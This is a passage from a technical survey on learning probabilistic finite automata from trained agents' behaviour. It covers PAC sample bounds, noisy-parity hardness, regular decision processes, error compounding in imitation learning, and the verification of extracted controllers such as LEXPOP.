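Suppose an agent ends each episode at a door, which it either opens or leaves shut. It opens the door 50% of the time after taking the left corridor and 51% of the time after taking the right. The states reached through the two corridors differ in nothing else, so $\mu = 0.01$.

Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, give a sample size for comparing just two states. To estimate the largest difference between their continuations to within $\alpha$, when more than a share $3\beta$ of episodes reach each state, it is enough to record

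$$\max\left\{\frac{3}{\alpha^2\beta}\ln\frac{12}{\alpha^2\beta\delta},\ \frac{1}{2\beta^2}\ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right\}$$

episodes. Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.01 requires $\alpha = 0.005$. The table sets this beside other ways of separating the two states, with $\delta = 0.05$ throughout and, in the last row, the corridor's values of $n$, $|\Sigma|$ and $\varepsilon$.

| Method | Data |
|---|---|
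| Ordinary comparison of two proportions, with a 5% chance of error either way | 54,000 visits to each state |
| Alergia's test, once its threshold has fallen to 0.01 | 74,000 visits to each state |
| Balle and colleagues' bound, if over 30% of episodes reach each state | 22 million episodes |
| The same bound, if only just over 0.3% do | 2.8 billion episodes |
| Palmer and Goldberg's bound for the whole structure | 43 billion episodes |

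Even the first row requires more data than most logs of language-model agents contain. The SWE-agent logs that Cho and colleagues used contain a few thousand visits per state. With 3,000 visits to each of two states, an analyst can reliably detect a gap of about four percentage points between them, but not a gap of one point.

Merging the two states would do no harm here. The merged state would open the door about 50.5% of the time, and no probability computed for complete episodes would be off by more than 0.005. But a small $\mu$ does not always make merging harmless, which is why the PAC bounds need $\mu$. Two states can give almost the same probability to each individual continuation and still behave very differently.

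### Noisy parity

Suppose an agent sees 20 random bits, one at a time, and then goes left or right. It counts the 1s at certain secret positions. It goes left if the count is odd and right if it is even, but does the opposite 10% of the time. An automaton can describe this agent with two states per position, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count, and about half of all episodes reach each state.

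Suppose the first position is one of the secret ones, and consider the two states after the first bit. The remaining bits can take $2^{19}$ equally likely values. For each of them, one state leads to "left" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The probability of any single continuation therefore differs between the two states by $0.8 \times 2^{-19}$, or about 1.5 in a million. Summed over all continuations, the difference is 1.6 out of a possible 2. If an algorithm merges these two states, the automaton will predict left and right with equal probability in every episode.

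Finding the secret positions from such data is the problem of learning a noisy parity function. Balle and colleagues note that all known algorithms for this problem take more than polynomial time. Kearns and colleagues proved in 1994 that a method that learns every PDFA in time polynomial in the number of states, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ would also solve noisy parity. The PAC bounds don't conflict with this result because they also depend on $1/\mu$, which doubles with every extra bit, so the time they allow grows exponentially with the number of bits.

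The obstacle is computation, since Abe and Warmuth showed that a polynomial number of samples is enough even without any condition on $\mu$. With 20 bits there are about a million possible sets of secret positions. The right set predicts about 90% of the agent's choices and a wrong one about 50%, so 100 episodes are enough to identify the right set more than 99% of the time. But the analyst has to try every set, and with 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ of them.

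Balle and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that compare the continuations of states, as all the PDFA algorithms above do. At reasonable precision, any such algorithm needs more than $(1/\mu)^c$ comparisons, for every $c < 1$. The hard cases in the proof are parities without noise, which other methods can learn in polynomial time. A much faster algorithm may therefore exist for some targets, but it would have to do something other than compare continuations.

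Trained agents probably don't often compute parities over secret positions, but probability is often spread thinly over many continuations, even in tasks that are otherwise easy.

### Regular decision processes

A regular decision process is an environment whose next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton. For example, an agent may enter a restricted area only if it asked for permission earlier. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) uses PDFA learning to find good policies in such environments.

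Their learner explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, and ends the episode at each step with a small fixed probability. Under this policy, the environment's traces come from a PDFA. The learner reconstructs this PDFA with AdaCT, an adaptive version of Clark and Thollard's algorithm that needs a bound on the number of states but not on $\mu$. The learner then treats the automaton's states as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process and computes the best action for each. During an episode, the final policy tracks the automaton's current state and takes the best action for that state.

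How long this takes depends on three properties of the environment besides its size. The reachability $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which random actions lead to any given state within $n$ steps. The distinguishability $\mu$ is defined much as before, under random actions. The degree of determinism $\eta$ is the smallest nonzero probability of any observation. If the learner knows an upper limit $n$ on the number of states, the expected number of actions before its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best is, up to logarithmic factors,

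$$\frac{|A|\,n\,|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2} + \frac{n^2|\Sigma|^2|A|^2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and $m$ columns. Each column has an enemy in one of its two cells, and the probabilities of the two cells swap every time the agent runs into an enemy. The automaton's $2m$ states track the column and whether the probabilities are currently swapped. Suppose there are ten columns, each enemy is in its more likely cell with probability 0.9, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Then $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.05$. None of these values is very small, but the sample size in the proof is still more than $10^{21}$ episodes. Polynomial growth is a theoretical improvement over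 comparing individual histories, which would take exponentially many episodes, but the bound is too large to be usable even for a grid of 20 cells.

Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that none of the parameters can be left out, assuming that noisy parity is hard to learn. For $\mu$, the proof uses an environment that hides a parity function. For $\eta$, it uses an observation so unlikely that the learner may never see it, and therefore may never learn which action is best afterwards. For $\rho$, it uses a state that can be reached only through a long series of coin tosses.

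The same quantities matter for the logs of a trained agent, but the agent's policy determines which states the episodes reach. A well-trained agent avoids failures that random exploration reaches fairly often. The states in which it behaves badly may therefore have a much smaller $\rho$ than under random actions, and an analyst who has only logs can't increase it.

### Comparing sets of traces

*Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) shows that RegORL, the best earlier method for learning from a fixed log, can need exponentially many episodes in simple environments. The example is a T-shaped maze. From the first observation, the agent learns whether the goal is north or south of a junction at the end of a corridor. Along the corridor, each observation takes one of two values at random and carries no information.

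Suppose the recorded agent walks straight to the junction, sees ten of these random observations on the way and then tosses a coin to decide which way to turn. Throughout the corridor, two states differ only in whether going north will bring a reward. Any single continuation has probability $2^{-11}$, so by the old measure the two states are only about 0.0005 apart. But the set of all continuations in which the agent goes north and gets a reward has probability 0.5 from one state and 0 from the other.

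Deb and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of sets. For a chosen family $\mathcal{X}$ of sets of traces, the distance between two states with continuation probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

$$L_{\mathcal{X}}(P, Q) = \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} |P(X) - Q(X)|.$$

If every set in $\mathcal{X}$ contains a single trace, this distance equals $L_\infty$. The paper builds richer families from simple patterns, such as all traces of a given length in which one symbol appears and another appears later. In the maze, these families raise the distance from about 0.0005 to 0.5. The number of visits needed to separate two states grows with the inverse square of the distance, so the number needed falls by a factor of about a million.

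Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) presented the main idea in an earlier version of the work, *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*. Both versions also save memory with a count-min sketch, a small table of shared counters that may overestimate how often a trace occurred but never underestimates it. Guttman (2005) had extended state merging to a somewhat larger class of automata by generalising $\mu$ in *Learnability of Probabilistic Automata via Oracles*.

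Noisy parity is still hard. To separate its states, the family would have to contain the set of traces with an odd number of 1s at the secret positions, and there are exponentially many candidates for that set. The analyst has to guess which patterns matter. For a coding agent's logs, patterns like "edits a file and later runs the tests" seem a reasonable guess, but if the agent's memory concerns something else, the algorithm may merge states it should keep apart.

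### An error bound for every trace

*PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) learns a PDFA from a neural network that gives a probability for the next symbol after any history. The analyst must be able to read these probabilities, not just watch the agent act. The algorithm is based on L#, a recent relative of L* that keeps a tree of histories instead of a table.

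As in other state-merging methods, red nodes are accepted states and blue nodes are their undecided successors. Let $x_b$ be the history that leads to a blue node $q_b$, and let $P(x_b)$ be the network's probability that the trace is exactly $x_b$ and then ends. Let $\pi(x_b)$ be the automaton's probability for the same trace, and $\pi(q)$ its probability of stopping at node $q$. The algorithm may merge $q_b$ into a red node $q_r$ if

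$$d(q_r, q_b) = \left|\frac{\pi(x_b)}{\pi(q_b)}\,\pi(q_r) - P(x_b)\right| \le \mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is a tolerance the analyst chooses, not the distinguishability. The first term is the probability the trace would have after the merge. The condition must also hold for every other pair of nodes that the merge forces together. If several red nodes qualify, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest $d$. If none qualifies, the blue node becomes red.

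Once no blue nodes remain, the algorithm tests the automaton against the network. Any trace on which the two differ by more than $\mu$ is a counterexample. If the algorithm finds one, it undoes all merges, adds the counterexample to the tree and starts merging again.

Their theorem covers a network that is equivalent to a PDFA with $n$ states and answers queries without noise. The algorithm then stops after finitely many rounds with an automaton of at most $n$ states, and

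$$|P(x) - \pi(x)| \le \mu \quad \text{for every trace } x.$$

The theorem also requires a test that finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Baumgartner and Verwer acknowledge that nobody can check every trace, so they use random ones. They also note that many real systems are more complex than a PDFA.

They tested the method on recurrent networks trained on network traffic (CTU-13), file-system logs (HDFS) and supercomputer logs (BGL). Each table cell gives the number of states and the largest error on up to 20,000 test traces.

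| Data | $\mu = 10^{-3}$ | $\mu = 10^{-5}$ | $\mu = 10^{-7}$ | $\mu = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 14; $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 121; $9.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1,493; $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3,644; $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| HDFS | 1; $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | same automaton | 14; $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 798; $7.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| BGL | 16; $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 165; $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 918; $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3,500; $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |

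The largest error exceeds $\mu$ in nine of the eleven cells with values. The last BGL run hit a limit on the number of states, but the others finished normally, so the random tests must have missed counterexamples. In one case, the automaton was accurate for seven repetitions of the same log message, then underestimated the probability of further repetitions by several orders of magnitude. The message was common in the test data, but random strings over 321 symbols almost never repeat one symbol ten times in a row.

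The bound is also weaker than it looks, because the probability of any particular trace shrinks with its length. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right with equal probability for 20 steps. Each trace has probability $2^{-20}$, or about $10^{-6}$. With $\mu = 10^{-5}$, an automaton can give any of these traces probability zero, or ten times its true probability, and still satisfy the bound. It can even exclude seven eighths of the possible traces. For example, an automaton that always goes left on the first three steps would give each trace that begins this way probability $2^{-17}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and all the others zero, so every error would be below $\mu$.

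The merge rule has the same weakness. Suppose an episode ends with probability 0.3 at the blue node and 0.5 at the red one. If the history that leads to the blue node has probability 0.01, merging the nodes changes the trace's probability by 0.002. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.001, so the rule rejects the merge. If the history has probability 0.001, the change is only 0.0002 and the rule allows the merge, even though the nodes differ just as much.

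A typical 20-step stretch of the real SWE-agent logs also has a probability of around one in a million, because about one bit of uncertainty remains at each step once the previous symbol is known.

In the HDFS results, the one-state automaton had a largest error of about $10^{-6}$, well within the tolerance of $10^{-3}$. But when Baumgartner and Verwer used the automata to detect anomalies, by flagging traces that contain an improbable step, the one-state automaton scored an AUROC of 0.4, which is worse than chance. The 14-state automaton scored 0.92 and the network 0.99. For an agent with long episodes, a limit on $L_1$ or on the error at each step would be far more informative than a limit on the largest error.

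### Accuracy for temporal properties

Small errors at each step don't guarantee accurate answers about long runs either. Suppose that in some state an agent fails with probability 0.001, succeeds with probability 0.001 and otherwise tries again. It eventually fails half the time. If the learned model has the right probability for success but 0.002 for failure, it predicts eventual failure two thirds of the time, so an error of 0.001 in one transition probability produces an error of about 0.17 in the answer.

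Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, bound the error in such answers directly. They consider properties written in the temporal logics LTL and CTL, which are formal languages for describing how a run unfolds. They prove that no learning method can guarantee a single error limit for all LTL properties, but they give a method that guarantees one for all CTL properties. Their method estimates probabilities with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count to each transition so that none gets probability zero. For a single property about the time until a failure, plain frequencies are enough.

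Requiring accuracy on every LTL formula is too demanding, as a coin example shows. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.5 and the learned one is 0.51. An LTL formula can describe the event that more than 50.5% of the first 100,000 tosses are heads. This event has a probability below 0.1% for the true coin and above 99.9% for the learned one. However small the error in the learned probability, a formula about enough tosses produces a similar gap. CTL formulas can't count tosses this way, because their basic statements concern whether a run stays among certain states until it reaches certain others, and a finite chain has only finitely many sets of states.

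The impossibility result applies to chains that run forever. If every episode ends, a bound on $L_1$ covers all properties of complete episodes at once, including those expressed in LTL. Obtaining this bound requires either a much larger sample when episodes are long or a structure that the analyst already knows.

### The guarantees compared

Two of the guarantees in the table, Cho and colleagues' bound on unseen transitions and Angluin's random tests, are for simpler settings. All of the guarantees apply to the symbols that the abstraction map produces and assume that the agent doesn't change while the analyst collects data.

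| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Access | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit (Carrasco and Oncina) | the traces come from a PDFA | recorded episodes | nothing after any finite number of episodes |
| Unseen transitions (Cho and colleagues) | every transition appears in at least a share $p_{\min}$ of traces | recorded episodes | the chance of missing a transition |
| Random tests (Angluin) | deterministic agent | chosen histories | the share of test histories with a wrong action |
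| L* for Markov decision processes, exact version (Tappler and colleagues) | finitely many states, perfect answers to both kinds of query | chosen histories and exact output probabilities | all error, which is zero |
| The same, with sampling | finitely many states | chosen histories, many runs of each | nothing after any finite number of runs |
| PAC in $KL$ (Clark and Thollard) | a PDFA with known limits on $n$, $\mu$ and $L$ | recorded episodes | $KL$ |
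| PAC in $L_1$ (Palmer and Goldberg) | a PDFA with known limits on $n$ and $\mu$ | recorded episodes | the error for any set of complete traces |
| PAC reinforcement learning (Ronca and De Giacomo) | a regular decision process | free exploration of the environment | the reward lost compared with the best policy |
| The same from a log (Deb and colleagues) | patterns that separate the states, and a log that covers what the best policy does | recorded episodes with rewards | the reward lost compared with the best policy |
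| Error on every trace (Baumgartner and Verwer) | the network is a PDFA, perfect answers to both kinds of query | chosen histories and exact output probabilities | the error on one trace at a time |
| Temporal properties (Bazille and colleagues) | a Markov chain whose states the analyst can see | sampled runs | the error for every CTL property |

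## From matching the agent's actions to guarantees about its performance

An automaton that picks the same action as the agent at 99% of steps can still disagree with it at least once in most episodes. If the disagreements are independent, an episode of 100 steps contains none with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one. Without independence, that share could be anything from 1%, if the automaton is wrong at every step of one episode in 100, to 100%, if it is wrong exactly once in every episode.

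Disagreements between the automaton and the agent matter more when the automaton chooses the actions. One wrong action can then lead to situations that the agent would never have reached, where nobody has compared the two.

### How errors compound

The standard results on this problem come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's recorded actions. Learning an automaton from an agent's logs is behaviour cloning with the agent as the expert.

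Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss in performance can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose episodes last $T$ steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average share of steps in the agent's own episodes at which the automaton would act differently. If $J$ is the expected total reward, then

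$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{automaton}) \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the disagreement rate at step $t$, and run the agent and the automaton side by side with the same random events. Until they first disagree, they see the same observations. The first disagreement therefore comes at step $t$ in at most a share $\varepsilon_t$ of episodes. In the worst case the automaton earns nothing from then on, which costs at most $T-t+1$. The expected loss is at most

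$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, the total reward available. If errors are independent and the automaton never recovers from an error, the actual loss is about 37. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 10 and the loss is about 4.9.

This kind of failure can easily occur when the copy has memory. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In terms of automata, suppose a copy has one bit of memory and updates it wrongly with probability 0.01 at each step. A test that restores the correct bit before every step finds one mistake per 100 steps on average. If the copy runs on its own,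 a wrong bit stays wrong until another error flips it back, so the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is about 29.

### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic

The bound assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. Often it can't. Ross and colleagues let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and prove that the loss is at most

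$$u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

The value of $u$ is small if a mistake wastes only one move, such as bumping into a wall, and large if the agent walks past the only key. With $u = 2$, the loss in the example falls from 100 to 2. However, $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate on the histories that the automaton produces, not the agent's. Ross and colleagues collect these histories with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the current copy, queries the expert for its action at each step, adds the answers to the data and trains again. To use DAgger for automaton extraction, the analyst must still be able to query the agent.

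The bound is also loose when most disagreements occur in a few episodes. Let $D$ be the share of the agent's episodes in which the automaton would disagree at least once, and $R$ the largest possible total reward. By the same side-by-side argument, the loss is at most $RD$. If $D$ is 1%, the automaton loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000. The share of episodes without a disagreement is therefore a better guide to performance than the share of steps without one.

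Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, build on this idea of comparing whole episodes. They show that if the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, behaviour cloning from $n$ episodes loses reward of order

$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n},$$

with no further dependence on $T$. For an agent with three observations, three actions and at most ten memory states, any machine of that size that fits 10,500 random episodes loses at most 1% of $R$, with 95% confidence, because it errs in at most 1% of episodes. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that copies did no worse on longer episodes, once they had scaled the rewards to make the lengths comparable.

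*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even one that queries a deterministic expert. But its experts may follow a separate rule at every time step, so what a learner finds out about step 5 doesn't help at step 6. A finite automaton uses the same table at every step, so this proof does not contradict the claim above. For experts that choose at random, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable if every step carries a reward.

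The assumption most likely to fail for a trained network is that it belongs to $\Pi$, since there may be no small automaton exactly equivalent to it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested copies that could not represent their expert, in partially observable tasks. Errors grew strongly with episode length under behaviour cloning, and less under DAgger. The paper suggests that this mismatch, rather than a shortage of data, may be the main reason errors compound. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better from recordings alone in the worst case, but leaves open whether querying the expert would help. The problem is worse for continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, where errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure, according to a proof cited in *Action Chunking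 and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

### Letting the automaton take over

These bounds are unnecessary if the automaton replaces the network. An analyst with a model of the environment can compute exactly how well the automaton performs and then deploy it. Hudák and colleagues do this with LEXPOP, a system for planning in partially observable environments.

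LEXPOP turns a complete model of the environment into a fast simulator. It runs 256 copies of the simulator in parallel to train a recurrent network with 32 memory units, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. It then records about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and extracts a stochastic finite-state controller in one of two ways.

One method is Alergia, using a chi-squared test instead of the usual Hoeffding threshold. This test distinguishes states better but produces slightly larger controllers. If the network is equivalent to some finite controller, Alergia finds that controller in the limit of unlimited data.

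The other is a surrogate called SIG, for self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network. SIG is a second recurrent network that learns to predict the recorded actions, but its memory can only be one of $k$ states, where the analyst chooses $k$. At each step it computes a vector $p$ with one score per memory state and forms

$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{p + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where the entries of $g$ are independent random draws from a Gumbel distribution. When the temperature $\tau$ is high, $y$ is a smooth mixture of the memory states, so gradients can pass through it. As $\tau$ falls toward zero, $y$ comes to select a single state, with the probabilities given by $\text{softmax}(p)$. Training lowers $\tau$ gradually. Unlike a quantized bottleneck, this allows random memory updates and needs no straight-through estimator. To read off the controller, LEXPOP puts the finished surrogate in each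 memory state, shows it each observation, and records the probabilities of every action and every next memory state. SIG has no convergence guarantee.

In the last step, the model checker Storm takes the Markov chain over pairs of an environment state $s$ and a memory state $q$, and computes the value of each pair from

$$V(s,q) = \sum_{a} \lambda(a \mid q,o)\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s',q'} P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q)\big)\, V(s',q'),$$

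where $r$ is the reward, $o$ the observation in $s$, $\lambda$ the controller's action probabilities and $P$ the chain's transition probabilities. The value of the starting pair is the controller's expected total reward.

Suppose every action in the slippery corridor costs 1. The two-state key-and-door agent needs one action at the door and an average of $1/0.9$ actions in each of the three earlier cells, because a tenth of moves slip. Its expected cost is therefore $1 + 3/0.9 \approx 4.33$.

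The result is valid as long as the environment model is correct, even if training or extraction produced a bad controller, which would get a low value. Hudák and colleagues could therefore add artificial rewards during training to help the network learn, then leave them out of the verification.

### How well the controllers performed

Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers directly in the model. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem, while LEXPOP took about 23 minutes to train a network and 2 to 8 minutes to extract a controller. Higher values are better throughout the table, and the values for the last three problems are probabilities of reaching a goal. LEXPOP's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs, and only the network's value is estimated by simulation.

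| Problem | Environment states | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | Memory states, Alergia | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | 5 | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | 11 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.99 |
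| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.58 |

With either extraction method, LEXPOP beat SAYNT on the five largest problems. On the large problems, SAYNT mostly relied on an initial policy without memory and could not improve it. SAYNT clearly won on Rocks because of LEXPOP's training. Even before extraction, LEXPOP's network scored far below SAYNT's controller. The two methods did not differ significantly on Maze.

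SIG produced significantly better controllers than Alergia on Rocks, Intercept and both Network problems, and the two were about equal on the rest. SIG's controllers were also up to six times faster to verify.

All of SIG's controllers had three memory states, but this was the maximum that Hudák and colleagues allowed, so it doesn't measure how much memory the networks used. Having so few states doesn't make the controllers readable either. Evade has 158,000 possible observations, so a three-state controller for it is a table of about 474,000 rows, which a model checker can handle easily but a person can't.

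### Controllers for a family of environments

An exact value is only as accurate as the environment model, and an analyst may not know which of several models is right. For this case, a second version of LEXPOP looks for one controller that does well even in the worst of a finite family of models. It trains a network on a few members of the family, extracts a controller and uses the tool PAYNT to find the member where that controller does worst. It then adds this member to the training set and repeats.

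The baseline here was RFPG, which improves a controller by following the gradient of its worst-case value. Each method had a one-hour time limit. The values are the worst case over the whole family, again averaged over the middle half of ten runs, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of memory states.

| Problem | Models in family | RFPG | Alergia | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 (7.7) | 294.68 (2.8) |
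| Obstacles | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 (2.5) | −218.29 (2.9) |
| Network | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 (4.3) | 3.78 (3.0) |
| Avoid | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 (6.6) | −163.15 (3.0) |
| Drone | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10.0) |
| Avoid, larger | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 (4.4) | −170.53 (8.8) |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 (10.1) | −86.86 (5.2) |

RFPG won on Rover and Obstacles, whose models have at most a few hundred states, and LEXPOP did better on the rest. LEXPOP's two widest margins, on Drone and Moving obstacles, are somewhat inflated, because RFPG's gradients took so much computation there that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single memory state. Of the two extraction methods, SIG was significantly better on Rover and Moving obstacles, and Alergia was not significantly better on any.

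Extraction lost more performance here than in the single-model problems. On the larger Avoid problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of the surrogate with ordinary continuous memory, and it performed as well as the network. The loss therefore came from the limit of ten memory states, not from poor imitation. Replacing a network with a controller brings both the guarantee and this loss in performance.

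### What the verified value implies for the network

The verified value is the controller's, and it applies to the network only with a bound on how much the two differ. That bound has to be very tight. Suppose episodes of the single-model Drone problem last at most 600 steps, and the goal is to show from the controller's success probability of 0.58 that the network succeeds at least half the time. By the side-by-side argument, the two success probabilities differ by at most $T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. To keep this difference below 0.08, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 1 in 7,500.

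For tasks without a fixed end, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a bound in terms of the discount factor $\gamma$:

$$|V_{\text{copy}} - V_{\text{expert}}| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the episode's length, and the bound again grows with its square. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, values can be as high as 100, and an average distance of just 0.001 allows a gap of 20.

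Simulating the network is a much better way to estimate a simple success rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 512 independent runs estimate its success probability to within 0.06 with 95% confidence, without an automaton. Exact verification is more valuable for rare failures. If none of 512 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%. The product chain gives the controller's failure rate exactly, however small it is.

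### Distillation with a learned model of the environment

LEXPOP needs a correct model of the environment, which is rarely available outside simulations. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez instead learn a discrete model from the agent's behaviour, then estimate how far the model is from the real environment (*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, 2021).

The method starts from a trained memoryless policy in an environment with continuous states. An autoencoder learns a map $\phi$ from environment states to binary codes, a Markov decision process over these codes, and a simplified version of the policy that acts on them. If the actions are continuous, it also learns a small set of discrete actions. Labels such as "failed" have their own bits in the code, so $\phi$ cannot merge a failed state with a safe one. The simplified policy can run both in the discrete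 model, where a model checker can analyse it, and in the real environment, where $\phi$ translates each state first.

Two losses measure the quality of the model. With $R$ and $P$ for the real rewards and transition probabilities, and bars for those of the discrete model, they are

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}\; d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

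Here $\phi P$ is the real distribution over the next code, $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, and the averages run over the situations that the simplified policy meets in the real environment. If both losses are zero, states and their codes are bisimilar in all those situations. Otherwise, the losses limit a bisimulation distance, which measures how differently the future can unfold from a real state and from its code. For distances based on labels, the average is at most

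$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a goal or a failure. For discounted rewards, the bound is $(L_R + \gamma K L_P)/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ depends on how large the discrete model's values can get.

Nobody can compute $L_P$ directly, because the real transition probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues instead run the simplified policy and average

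$$1 - \bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t\big),$$

the probability that the model gave to everything other than what actually happened. In expectation this is never smaller than $L_P$. They show that $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps are enough to estimate both losses to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For the values in their experiments, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, this is about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality for independent samples, and successive steps of an episode are not independent, so the number actually needed may be higher.

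The experiments covered CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, Pendulum and Lunar Lander, with codes of 9 to 16 bits, or 512 to 65,536 states. Training needed special precautions, because without them the autoencoder soon mapped everything to a single code. The simplified policies trained with these precautions eventually scored about as well as the originals. The reward loss stayed low, but the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs.

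Those transition losses are too high for a useful guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.2 gives an upper bound of 19.8 on the error in a probability, even though that error can never exceed 1. A bound of 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005.

Part of the problem is that the estimate also counts ordinary randomness as error, as Delgrange and colleagues note. A perfect model of the slippery corridor has an $L_P$ of zero, but at each of the first three cells, the slips alone bring the estimate to $1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$ on average. An estimated loss of 0.2 can therefore come from an excellent model or a poor one. The good scores show that the simplified policies work, but they are ordinary test results, and the formal bound adds little to them.

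*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, changes the training objective to target the quantities in the guarantees more directly. The new method produces simplified policies up to ten times faster and generally yields better discrete models. As in LEXPOP, the guarantees apply to the simplified policy, not to the original network.

### Checking without an environment model

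If no model is available, an analyst can look for failures by learning one and testing its predictions on the real system. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) does this for systems that respond at random to inputs the tester controls. The system could be an agent together with its environment, and the inputs could be user requests or disturbances.

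The tool ProbBBC learns a Markov decision process of the system using the version of L* for random outputs. A model checker then finds the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given event, such as a communication error, most likely in the model. ProbBBC runs this strategy on the real system many times and applies a statistical test to check whether the event is as frequent as predicted. If the test finds a difference, ProbBBC looks for a trace that exposes it and uses that trace to improve the model. Otherwise, it compares the model and the system on random inputs before accepting the result.

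In experiments on simulated devices and protocols, ProbBBC's estimated probabilities were usually close to the true ones. It also tended to find better strategies than an earlier method that sampled mostly from its current best strategy and often got stuck.

A high failure probability from ProbBBC is solid evidence, because the tester has seen the failures on the real system. A low probability is much weaker evidence, because it means only that no strategy in the learned model causes the failure more often, and the real system may have a state that no test reached.

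## Testing the automaton against the trained network

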